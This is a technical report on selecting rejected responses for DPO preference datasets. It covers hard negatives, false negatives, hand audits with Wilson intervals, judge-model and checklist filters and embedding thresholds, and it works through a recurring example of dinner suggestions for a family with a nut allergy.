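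The baseline was DPO with a randomly picked rejected response. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, MC-PO raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 33.7% to 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 60.3% to 63.8% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a judge model to score responses to open-ended requests. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained more, but the size of its gain is uncertain because its results with random picks varied widely across three runs. When an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model wrote all the candidates, MC-PO gained 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.8 on Arena-Hard. Always taking the candidate with the highest $w_i$ did no better than sampling, and always taking the lowest gave worse and more erratic results.

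Closeness in wording, however, can hurt training. Chen and colleagues made a near-copy of each chosen response by swapping two of its tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.1% when it always used the near-copy as the rejected response, and 23.6% when it picked the rejected response at random from a set that included the near-copy. MC-PO reached 29.0% on the same set. One likely cause of the 1.1% result is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. The cashew curry response is also a near-copy, but its five extra words change the meaning in a way that a random swap doesn't. A dataset made up entirely of such edits would still be risky.

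MC-PO also does not protect against false negatives. Its candidates ranked below the chosen response, but nobody had shown that they were wrong. In the dinner example, it picks the valid soup as often as the harmful cashew curry.

### Keeping solutions that are moderately wrong

Mathematics allows a more direct measure of how wrong a response is. The cut from about 600,000 sampled solutions to about 10,000 pairs in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* relied on a program called MathVerifier, which compares each solution with a reference solution. It gives six error scores and combines them into one number:

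$$\text{wrongness} = 0.25\,s_{\text{answer}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{logic}} + 0.15\,(s_{\text{algebra}} + s_{\text{content}} + s_{\text{steps}}) + 0.10\,s_{\text{order}}$$

The scores cover the final answer, contradictions between steps, algebraic and numerical errors, drift from the reference content, missing or unnecessary steps, and the order of the steps. The pipeline discards about 80,000 empty or broken solutions, then about 140,000 that are fully correct, then about 100,000 that are badly wrong. It takes rejected responses from the remaining 280,000, choosing those with a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one high score for structure or logic.

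In one example, a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly works out a price of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and answers $8.00 instead of $9.20. Its six scores give a wrongness of 0.37.

The researchers started DPO from a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had already trained on worked solutions. Random pairs, labelled only by whether the final answer was right, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.2% to 64.1%, while the selected pairs raised it to 67.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.1% with random pairs and to 80.1% with selected pairs. The researchers also gave each selected pair its own weight in the loss, between 0.5 and 2. They tested selection and weighting only together, so some of the gain may come from the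 weights.

The band can admit valid solutions and exclude some of the nearest misses. The five scores other than the final answer have a combined weight of 0.75, so a solution with the right answer falls inside the band if those five average 0.4 or more. A correct solution by a different method could score that way because its steps don't match the reference, and it would then become a false negative. Also requiring a wrong final answer would exclude these valid solutions. A solution that is perfect until a slip in the last line can fall below the band, because a wrong final answer adds only 0.25.

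### Many rejected responses in one loss

Some methods use several rejected responses for each chosen one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2026), using language models that recommend music, books or games. The chosen response is the item a user later picked, and the rejected responses are other items. One such method, DMPO, subtracts the average score of the rejected items from the score of the chosen one.

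On a music dataset, DMPO ranked the right item first in 62.2% of cases with one rejected item, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with fifteen. The training loss kept falling even where accuracy got worse. Meanwhile, the share of rejected items to which the model gave at least as high a probability as the chosen one grew from 6.3% to 7.6%.

For example, suppose DMPO compares the chickpea curry with fifteen rejected responses. The cashew curry still has the same score as the chickpea curry, and the other fourteen are off-topic replies that score 6 points lower. The margin is 6 × 14/15 = 5.6, which gives the whole group a weight of 0.004, and the cashew curry gets one fifteenth of that. If it were the only rejected response, its weight would be 0.5, about 2,000 times as much.

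Hu and colleagues' DynamicPO trains only on the rejected items to which the model assigns a higher probability than the chosen one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three clusters by probability and uses the top cluster. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each item. With nineteen rejected items, DynamicPO raised DMPO's accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. However, another loss, S-DPO, improved steadily without such selection, from 63.9% with one rejected item to 67.5% with nineteen. The damage thus depends on how a loss combines the rejected responses. Ordinary DPO with a separate pair for each rejected response should largely avoid it, because an easy pair reduces only its own weight.

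DynamicPO's selection is risky where labels are uncertain. A user who didn't pick a song may still like it, and the songs that the model ranks above the chosen one are the most likely to suit that user. The accuracy test can't measure this harm because it also counts every unpicked item as wrong.

### Failures of smaller models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that failures from smaller models usually worked better as rejected responses than failures from the student, the small model being trained. It is common to pair the student's own failures with chosen responses from a stronger model, because the student's own mistakes seem the most relevant ones to correct.

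In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were trained to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then trained with DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that had passed its tests. Only the source of the rejected response varied. It came from the model being trained, either before or after the imitation training, or from a smaller model. Every rejected program failed at least one unit test.

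The table gives the percentage of 5,000 new problems that each student solved, averaged over four attempts. In the "none" column, the student kept imitating the same chosen solutions without any rejected ones.

| Student | None | Own failures after imitation | Own failures before imitation | Best smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 (0.5B) |
| 14B | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 (3B) |
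| 32B | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 (3B and 7B) |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 (7B) |

In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller Qwen model, using the smaller model's responses as the rejected ones worked better than using either kind of the student's own failures. For the three smaller students, DPO on their own failures was worse than training without rejected responses. Generating the rejected responses with the smaller models also took 0.9% to 50.1% of the computation that the student-sized model needed.

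The advantage is less clear elsewhere. When the 72B student gave only its most probable solution, it solved 68.3% of the problems after training on its own earlier failures and 68.1% to 68.6% after training on those of smaller models. On mathematics, every student did better with failures from the best smaller source than with its own, but some smaller sources did not give this improvement. Cai and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

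A mixture experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the main result. For a 14B student, the researchers replaced a growing share of the student-sized model's failures with failures from a 1B Llama model. The student solved 59.73% of problems with no Llama failures, 61.6% when they made up a quarter of the mix, 62.0% at half, 62.7% at three quarters and 63.28% with Llama failures only.

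False negatives that the unit tests can detect can't explain the result either. Many correct programs marked as rejected among the students' own answers would have led DPO to teach them to avoid good code, but the tests had screened those programs out. Tests can still fail a correct program, for instance over an output format that the problem never specified. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong model's failures, since it makes fewer real mistakes, so they could explain a little of the difference. Where no tests exist, small models have a further advantage because more of their answers are wrong.

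### What those failures taught

The researchers next tested how much of the benefit depended on each rejected program being an attempt at the same problem. They replaced the rejected programs with random text of the same length, or with failed programs from other problems. They renamed the functions in those programs to fit the new problem and kept only programs that failed its tests. In another version, they also shuffled the code tokens. The table again shows the percentage of problems solved.

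| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Program from another problem, shuffled | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Program from another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Program for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response added almost nothing for three of the four student models. Using programs from other problems kept between half and all of the gain over gibberish, which suggests that much of what the students learned was about weak code in general and did not depend on the request. That helps train a better programmer, but a dataset about respecting context needs the part of the gain that does depend on the request, because a model can't learn to check for the daughter's allergy from a rejected dinner that would be wrong for anybody.

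An example in the paper helps explain why near misses may teach less. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program returns `max(xs)`. One wrong program returns `min(xs)`. Another returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. Rejecting the first wrong program teaches the model to select the maximum. The second already selects the maximum, as the correct program does, so that shared part cancels and the pair corrects only the unwanted lower limit of zero. A model that still makes basic mistakes gains more from the broader correction. The cashew curry is like the second program, but there the builder wants the narrow correction.

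### Selecting by reference likelihood

Cai and colleagues also measured how probable each rejected response was under the reference model. They used the log-probability per token:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. For every student, sources with a higher average $s$ tended to give worse results. Since sources differ in many other ways, the researchers then varied $s$ within each source. Each of five models wrote eight candidates per problem, and the researchers picked one at random, one with a preference for low values of $s$ and one with a preference for high values. They kept a problem only if all three picks passed the same fraction of its tests and differed in length by no more than 32 tokens.

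With candidates from the 1.5B model, a 14B student solved 63.14% of problems after training on the less probable failures, 62.39% after training on random ones and 61.88% after training on the more probable ones. Training on the less probable failures gave better results than training on the more probable ones for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

Likelihood doesn't explain the whole difference between sources, though. The less probable failures of the student-sized model had an average $s$ of −0.363 and led to 59.9%, while the more probable failures of the 7B model had an average of −0.183 and led to 61.5%. If only low likelihood mattered, the student-sized model's failures would have led to the higher percentage.

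The two methods use different quantities, which may explain why these results seem to contradict MC-PO. MC-PO favours responses whose probability has risen since training began, which can still be improbable under the reference model. The settings also differ. When an outside ranking supplied MC-PO's candidates, they were answers from several models to open-ended requests, whereas the programming experiments used programs that had failed tests, taken from one model at a time.

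### How much worse the rejected response should be

Many pipelines pair the best-rated response with the worst-rated one. A wide rating gap makes reversed labels unlikely, but it also tends to select easy negatives like the router instructions. Pan and colleagues' results give some reason to worry less about this choice, since improving the chosen responses helped consistently and the general quality of the rejected ones mattered little. Cai and colleagues' experiments limit that conclusion. With identical chosen responses, changing the source of the rejected ones moved the 7B student's result by 5.8 points. MC-PO's results also declined when the researchers removed the best-ranked candidates from its set.

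A rule from generative engine optimisation, the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI search tools cite them more, combines closeness with a safe gap. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, train a model to choose among 15 rewriting strategies, such as adding statistics or quotations. For each page they try up to 50 combinations of strategies and score each rewritten page five times. The combination with the highest average becomes the chosen response, provided that it clearly beats leaving the page alone. Another combination qualifies as the rejected response only if

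$$t = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_c^2 + \text{SE}_r^2}} > 1.86$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the average scores of the chosen combination and the candidate, and $\text{SE}_c$ and $\text{SE}_r$ are their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each average. Among the candidates that qualify, they take the one that differs from the chosen combination in the fewest strategies. If none qualifies, they drop the page.

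The same test can work for dinners. Suppose a judge model scores each dinner five times for this family, from 0 to 10. The chickpea curry averages 9.0 with a standard error of 0.3, the soup 8.6 with 0.4 and the cashew curry 2.0 with 0.5. The soup's $t$ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so it doesn't qualify. The cashew curry's $t$ is 12, and it is also the closest in wording to the chickpea curry, so it becomes the rejected response. This works only if the judge's scores account for the cashews. If the judge scored only how appetising each recipe sounds, the test would exclude the cashew curry, which is the best hard negative.

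The rule needs two safeguards. With many candidates, some that are as good as the chosen response will pass the test by luck, so a builder can score the chosen response and the selected rejected one again before accepting the pair. The test also doesn't show how much worse a response is, and with enough scores even a trivial difference passes. If the judge scored each dinner 100 times and the averages stayed the same, the soup's $t$ would rise to about 3.6, although the soup would be no worse a dinner. Setting a maximum score for rejected responses, such as 4 out of 10, prevents a good response from being rejected over a trivial difference.

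Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite in *E-GenRM*. They built a reward model for a shopping assistant and based its labels on what users did later. In some pairs, the chosen response recommends the product a user bought, and the rejected one recommends a similar product the user had considered. For the last stage of training, they looked for pairs in which both responses met the stated requirements but about half of the teacher model's judgments contradicted the label. They also took pairs with similar overall scores. These hard examples made up only 135 of the 747 in that stage, but accuracy was 5.09 percentage points higher than after the same training without them, a difference of about 19 of the 373 test decisions.

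Disagreement is usable there because the purchase gives evidence that the teacher model doesn't have. The aim also differs, since this reward model has to rank two products that both suit the request. In this report's terms, the rejected products are false negatives, and training on such pairs with DPO would make a model less likely to recommend suitable products. Without a purchase or similar evidence, the pairs on which judges disagree would mostly be ties.

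### Choosing among the dinners

The table shows which of the four candidates each rule would pick. It uses the invented vectors and scores from the examples above.

| Selection rule | Pick |
|---|---|
| Highest embedding similarity to the chickpea curry | Cashew curry |
| MC-PO sampling | Cashew curry or lentil soup, 42% each |
| Closest in wording among those significantly worse | Cashew curry |
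| Judges split evenly on which dinner is better | Lentil soup |
| Lowest probability under the reference model | Probably the router instructions |

Choosing rejected responses with low reference likelihood helped in the programming experiments because every candidate was a tested failure on the same problem. In an unfiltered set, the same rule favours irrelevant text, and gibberish had little value as a rejected response.

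The builder should therefore check whether each candidate is valid before choosing among them by difficulty. For this family, that means checking whether a dinner contains meat or nuts or takes more than half an hour. The soup breaks none of these constraints, so it can't be the rejected response, and neither could a reworded chickpea curry. The two remaining curries break different constraints, so each should have its own pair, where an easier comparison can't reduce its weight.

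The results with near-copies and smaller models are a reason to add rejected dinners that aren't edits of the gold answer. A small model might suggest peanut noodles, which the check would confirm as a real failure and which differ from the chickpea curry by more than a few words. None of these experiments tested a dataset about personal constraints, so the best mix of edited recipes and small-model failures is unknown. A builder can find a reasonable one by training models on a few mixtures, from all edited recipes to all small-model failures, and testing each model on new families. Some of those families should be able to eat nuts, because otherwise a model that has only learned to avoid cashews would score as well as one that checks for the allergy.

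## Finding out how many rejected responses are in fact valid

The dinner request is easy to check because the user stated every constraint. Most datasets mix thousands of requests with no such list, and until somebody reads a sample, the builder doesn't know whether 1% or 30% of the rejected responses are valid. Reading also shows why the valid ones are there, which matters because different causes need different repairs. There are five main causes:

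1. A request has several good answers, and the dataset has only one gold answer. The lentil soup is a case of this.
2. Part of the context is missing. Suppose the user mentioned her daughter's allergy in an earlier message, and the pipeline saved only the last one. Nothing in the saved context rules out the cashew curry, so the pair teaches the model to avoid cashews for no stated reason.
3. The response contains an error that doesn't matter. A soup recipe that names the wrong country of origin for red lentils still makes a safe dinner.
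4. Users want different things, and the label reflects the taste of whoever supplied it.
5. A verifier fails a correct answer. If the answer key has 1/2 and the program compares the text character by character, it fails 0.5. The key itself can also be wrong.

### Differing tastes and unsteady ratings

Reasons to prefer a rejected response are easy to find. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, gave language models a prompt and two responses from existing preference data, and asked them to briefly describe a user who would prefer a specified one of the responses. For a prompt about taking brownies to a cake sale, the chosen response was direct, which suits someone who likes simplicity, while the rejected one also covered packaging, which suits someone practical.

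GPT-4o then read each description and picked the response the described user would prefer. With descriptions from Llama 3.1 405B, it picked the intended response 91% of the time, and its accuracy on chosen and rejected responses differed by only 6 percentage points. Three doctoral students rated 80 descriptions and found those for chosen and rejected responses plausible, though they expected the descriptions for rejected responses to fit slightly fewer people.

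The 91% measures how well a model can describe a user who would want a given response, not the share of rejected responses that are valid. The researchers had also already filtered out unsafe or low-quality responses from two of their datasets. And the user described may not match the person asking. A model could easily describe someone who would prefer the cashew curry, but that person wouldn't be cooking for a child with a nut allergy. A more useful test is whether anyone who fits the stated context might reasonably prefer the rejected response. Someone who wants a lighter meal might prefer the soup, so that pair is worth checking again.

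Where people supplied the labels, the same person might not give the same label twice. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotation captures real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases in which one annotator had scored two very similar items. They found 683 such cases in PRISM, where people score model responses. In 136 of them (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people score the harmfulness of prompts, the same was true of 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

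These rates measure changes in one person's scores, not reversed choices between two responses. Someone who gives a response 60 points on Monday and 80 on Friday may prefer it to the alternative on both days. The PluriHarms rate also includes differences that a careful annotator should produce, because one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs of similar prompts. In the other three pairs, where the prompts had equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

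Some repeat scores from the same annotator still differ too much to ignore. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. A builder therefore can't rely on these traits to pick consistent annotators, and has to measure consistency by repeating some items.

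### Reading a sample by hand

The audit starts with a random sample of about 200 rejected responses. The rater sees the full context and one response, but not its label, the gold answer or the other response in the pair. She decides whether this user could accept and act on the response as it stands, and answers yes, no or "the context doesn't settle it". If she answers no, she writes down what the response conflicts with. Many unsettled cases suggest that context is missing.

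Asking raters which of two responses is better would not show whether the rejected one is valid, because a rater can prefer one response and still find the other acceptable. For example, a rater choosing between two dinner suggestions may prefer the curry but still think the soup is a good dinner.

Annotators also need to interpret the question the same way. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeated items won't reveal the difference. A specific question such as "Could she serve this to her family tonight?" leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether a response is helpful.

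If raters see only rejected responses, they may notice and start hunting for faults. Mixing in some gold answers and some obvious failures prevents this. It also shows how often raters reject good responses and accept bad ones.

Suppose the raters find 24 valid responses among the 200. The estimate is 12%, but another sample would give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval gives a range of true shares that are compatible with the count:

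$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share in the sample, $n$ is the sample size, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.12$ and $n = 200$, the centre is 0.127 and the half-width is 0.045, so the interval runs from 8.2% to 17.2%. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, that is about 4,100 to 8,600 false negatives. If the raters had found none, the interval would still extend to 1.9%, or about 940 pairs. Reading 800 responses and finding the same share would narrow the interval to 9.9% to 14.4%, but the added precision would rarely change the decision to screen.

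The interval covers only sampling error. Rater mistakes also bias the estimate, but the planted items allow a correction. Suppose raters reject 10% of the gold answers and accept 5% of the planted failures. If the true share of valid responses is $s$, raters will accept a share of $0.90s + 0.05(1-s)$. Setting this equal to the observed 0.12 gives $s = 0.082$, so more than a third of the apparent false negatives would be rater mistakes. The correction assumes that the planted failures are as hard to spot as the real ones, so some of them should be subtle, like the cashew curry.

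A dataset whose rejected responses come from several methods needs a separate sample for each method. Suppose the raters find 2 valid responses among 100 edits that break a named constraint, and 22 among 100 responses found by search. The pooled rate is 24 in 200, or 12%. But if edits make up 90% of the dataset, only 4% of the rejected responses are valid (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22%), and more than half of those valid responses come from the 10% found by search.

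### How far two raters agree

Raters can agree on what the context requires but disagree on which responses meet that requirement. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement while building a test of whether assistants apply a remembered preference at the right times.

In one of their cases, a user who accepts only single-origin coffee brewed by hand is at a counter in a market hall and wants advice on what to order. The user's wristband has enough credit for anything on sale in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. The preference, the request and the four candidate replies stay the same. One reply follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one is off-topic. If a builder turned the case into preference pairs, the reply that recommends a pour-over would be the chosen response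 in the first situation and the rejected one in the second.

GPT-5.5 generated the cases, and the researchers screened them in three stages:

1. A program checked the lengths of the replies, repeated wording and phrases that gave away the intended choice.
2. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, checked that the change of situation really changed whether the preference applied, that the request sounded natural in both situations, and that each had a usable answer.
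3. A Qwen model saw only the request and the four replies, without the preference or the situation, and picked the most appropriate reply. The researchers ran this three times and dropped a case if the model picked the preference-following reply more than once.

In all, 1,227 cases passed. The third stage is worth adapting for preference pairs, because a pair doesn't require attention to the context if a model can reliably pick the chosen response without it. This check finds easy negatives but not false ones. Without the user's constraints, neither the cashew curry nor the soup is clearly worse than the chickpea curry, so both pairs would pass.

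Two people then rated 200 cases, each with two situations. They agreed on whether the preference applied in 99.25% of the 400 situations, but on the full set of acceptable replies in only 62.0%, which required them to agree on all four replies at once. They agreed on single replies 87.7% of the time, and four independent judgments at that rate would all match in 59% of situations. Raters who audit one response at a time should therefore agree closer to 87.7% of the time, or disagree on about one response in eight. A third rater can settle these disagreements, or the builder can report the share of valid responses twice, counting the disputed ones first as valid and then as wrong.

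In 165 of the 200 cases (82.5%), both raters confirmed that the intended wrong reply, which follows the preference where it shouldn't apply, was unacceptable. Late edits probably explain some of the other 35 cases. Before the check, Lu and colleagues had revised 112 situations in 107 of the cases without changing the replies. In 16 of the revised cases, and none of the 93 unrevised ones, both raters found that the preference applied in the opposite situation from the one intended. These figures describe the revised sample, not all 1,227 cases, but they show why a builder who edits a context has to recheck the existing responses against it.

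### Asking a judge model

There are too many responses to read all 50,000 by hand, so the builder needs an automatic check, which they can test on the audit sample. Embedding filters take the least compute, but they measure similarity rather than validity. The checks below measure validity more directly.

A judge model can check whether each rejected response is acceptable in its context, and the builder drops the ones it accepts. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, used such a filter to train a model that searches descriptions of people. For each query, they took the ten most similar descriptions and ten random ones as negatives, then used Qwen2.5-72B to remove any that matched the query. Filtering the random ones also makes sense, because a broad query such as "first-year college students in the United States" fits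 many people.

The judge needs the full context. When *PairPref* withheld the situation, GPT-6 Astra picked the preference-following reply in 82.6% of the cases where that reply was wrong, compared with 14.7% when it could see the situation. Even with the situation shown, this error rate ranged from 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 57.4% for Grok 4.6 across the eight models tested.

The wording of the judge's question also matters. A classifier in the same study rated the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of cases. Its separate decisions on whether to apply the preference distinguished the situations better. It chose to apply the preference in 87.9% of the situations where it applied and 25.2% of those where it didn't. Any dinner recipe is relevant to a request for dinner, so a judge should instead decide whether the recipe breaks any stated constraint.

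Filtering rejected responses with a judge discards useful data even when the judge is accurate. Suppose 120 of 1,000 rejected responses are valid, and the judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Removing every response the judge accepts takes out 108 valid responses and 88 real failures. Of the 804 responses left, 12 (1.5%) are valid. The 88 lost failures are probably the ones that look most like good answers, which are the hard negatives the dataset needs.

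The audit sample gives only a rough estimate of the judge's detection rate. If the judge accepts 21 of the 24 valid responses, the rate in the sample is 87.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 69% to 96%. A builder who needs a better estimate can have people read more responses from the source with the most false negatives.

### Answering first and grading afterwards

A more specific check is to grade the result when a model uses the candidate for its intended purpose. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this to train a model that searches screenshots of web pages. The researchers wanted pages that resembled the right one but didn't answer the question. They started with the pages that an existing search model ranked highest, but some of those also contained the answer. They therefore had a language model try to answer the question from each page alone, and had the result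 graded as correct, wrong or impossible to answer. They dropped every page that led to a correct answer and kept the first two that remained.

The system scored 0.725 on question answering before any training with hard negatives, 0.723 after training with unfiltered ones, and 0.770 after training with filtered ones. This suggests that false negatives had cancelled out the benefit of the hard negatives, though the result comes from search and may not carry over to preference pairs.

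For dinner recipes, a model could list each recipe's ingredients and cooking time, and a program could compare the list with the user's constraints. The model then has a narrow task, and a recipe can't pass just because it sounds appetising. The check can still miss hidden ingredients, such as nuts in a bought sauce.

### Requiring a definite flaw

A rejected response often enters a dataset only because another response ranked higher. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, instead require evidence that the rejected response is faulty. They train models that answer questions about images, and have language models write a checklist of essential and additional points for each question. A judge scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1 three times, and the median is used. A response can be rejected only if it scores 0 on at least one essential point or 0.5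 on at least two. Its total must also be lower than the chosen response's by a set margin.

The original model averaged 81.14 on three tests. Training on pairs from a coarser, outcome-based filter lowered the average to 75.82, while training on the checklist pairs raised it to 82.69. The checklist method also requires chosen responses to meet a standard and favours pairs with large score differences, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of false negatives alone.

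Checklists raised the judge's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 71.7% to 74.8%. But Yu and colleagues excluded ties from those benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence that the judge can tell when both responses are acceptable.

A checklist for the dinner request would list "no meat", "no nuts" and "ready within half an hour". The soup meets all three, so it can't be a rejected response. If the checklist omits "no nuts", the cashew curry no longer counts as a hard negative. If it adds "is a curry", copied from the gold answer, the soup is wrongly rejected again. For open-ended requests, whoever writes the checklist should work from the context without seeing the gold answer. Yu and colleagues used reference answers where they trusted them, which suits questions with one correct answer.

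### Matching answers and discarding ties

When a task has one correct result, a program can compare final answers. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* used this check and also removed repeated questions, which together cut its mathematics set from 3,000 pairs to 1,659. The paper gives no separate counts for the two steps, so the number of false negatives among the 1,341 removed pairs is unknown.

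The new pairs are more informative, because only 2,475 of the 5,000 new problems yielded a usable wrong answer. Without the comparison, about half of the new rejected responses would have had the correct final answer. Most pairs in the final set were still easy. A judge model found the rejected solution obviously flawed in 3,018 of the 4,134 pairs and highly deceptive in only 59.

Legal questions rarely have a single answer to match responses against. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of retrieved passages, and three of those sets contained the supporting passage. A judge model labelled each of the 2,400 responses separately, as the hand audit does. It labelled whether the response attempted an answer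 and, if so, whether the passages supported the answer and whether it was correct and complete.

A program then compared responses to the same question and passages on those four labels in order, and the first label that differed decided which response was better. When the question couldn't be answered from the passages, only the first label counted, and declining to answer was better. The program discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. If it had picked a winner every time, the other two thirds would have become training pairs with no recorded difference in quality.

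Of the remaining pairs, 957 depended on whether the response attempted an answer. Another 38 depended only on completeness, and their rejected responses may be usable. In one example, the question is whether a court must excuse jurors who have seen pretrial publicity. The rejected response is a correct "No", and the chosen one adds that judges can usually deal with prejudice by instructing the jury.

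Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs using labels from three other judge models. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%, and the rest presumably became ties. The judges agreed least on whether the passages supported the answer. They gave the same label 84.3% of the time, but most responses were fully supported, so chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement. The judges were all language models, so they may share mistakes that a lawyer would catch.

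The table gives examples of the two mistakes that each check can make. They are illustrations, not cases from the studies.

| Check | Valid response it can leave as rejected | Real failure it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge | The soup, if the judge treats it as too light for dinner | The cashew curry, if the judge misses the last five words |
| Answer, then grade | A page with the right answer in a table that the model misreads | A page without the answer, if the model answers from memory |
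| Definite flaw | The soup, if the checklist asks for a curry | Peanut noodles, if the checklist leaves out nuts |
| Answer matching | A solution that gives 0.5 where the key has 1/2 | A solution that reaches the right number through a mistake |
| Discarding ties | A short, correct answer that loses on completeness | An answer with a serious error, paired with one that has the same label for a minor error |

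### What to do with a valid response

Dropping the pair is the safest choice, and the builder loses little by it if they made several candidates for each context. But requests with many good answers lose the most pairs, so the dataset shifts towards requests with few good answers. Replacing the rejected response with one that does fail for the same context prevents this shift.

Marking the pair as a tie keeps it in the dataset. Training on it requires a loss that handles ties. Even without such a loss, the pair is useful for testing, because a good reward model should give the curry and the soup similar scores.

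The valid response can also become a second chosen response. The soup could be paired with the same soup made with chicken stock, a one-word change that breaks the vegetarian constraint. This reduces one-sided noise because the soup now appears as a chosen response. Promoting a response requires stronger evidence than dropping the pair. If a judge mistakenly accepts the cashew curry, dropping it loses one hard negative, but promoting it trains the model to recommend nuts to this family. The builder should promote only responses that a person has confirmed. These should also be good answers, not just passable ones, since Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen responses mattered consistently.

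Some causes allow a more direct repair. If part of the context is missing, restoring it can make the original label correct. If a verifier marks 0.5 wrong because the answer key has 1/2, the builder should fix the comparison and rerun it on the whole dataset. If the label reflects taste, the builder can describe that taste in the context. Balepur and colleagues added their inferred descriptions to the prompts, so that a rejected response became the right one for a different user. For needs inferred from rejected responses, they report an average 66% improvement in personalisation over ordinary DPO.

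After the repairs, the builder should repeat the audit on a fresh sample of the remaining rejected responses. The builder can't reuse the first sample if it was used to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will do better on those responses than on the rest of the dataset.

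## Screening pairs with an embedding similarity threshold

A judge model must be called once for every response it checks, which takes a lot of compute when a builder samples dozens of candidates for each prompt. An embedding filter takes much less. It drops candidates that are too similar to the gold answer, on the assumption that a response very similar to a correct answer is probably also correct.

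Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) state this assumption for preference training in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*. They expect good responses to a request to resemble one another and bad responses to vary. In their example of a sum about tennis balls, every good response reaches 11, while bad ones can go wrong in many ways. Their example of a user who can't sleep fits the assumption less well. They expect good answers to be detailed, organised and on topic, but one might recommend a regular bedtime and another less coffee. Good answers to the dinner request can differ in the same way.

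The same assumption supports their argument for pairing one gold answer with many rejected responses. Let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ measure how much chosen and rejected responses vary in what they contribute to a training update. If the two contributions are uncorrelated, one gold answer with unlimited rejected responses is worth at most

$$\ell_{\max} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_c^2}$$

ordinary pairs, each with its own chosen response. If bad responses vary three times as much as good ones, the limit is 10 pairs. If both vary equally, it is only 2. The calculation also takes for granted that every rejected response is bad. If some are valid, the noise is one-sided, and more samples from the same source don't correct it.

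### Three kinds of cut-off

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect several candidates for each context.
2. Run the gold answer and every candidate through the same encoder, the network that computes embeddings.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each candidate and the gold answer.
4. Drop the candidates above a cut-off.
5. Choose one or more of the remaining candidates as rejected responses and pair them with the gold answer.

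Builders set the cut-off in different ways:

- A fixed cut-off is one number for the whole dataset, such as 0.92.
- A relative cut-off depends on how well the gold answer matches the request. With $e(\cdot)$ for the embedding of a text, $y_g$ for the gold answer and $\rho$ for a fraction such as 0.95, the builder drops candidate $y$ if $\cos(e(x), e(y)) > \rho\,\cos(e(x), e(y_g))$. The cut-off is then lower for a vague request that even the gold answer matches poorly. It suits candidates found by search, because the search has already scored each one against the request.
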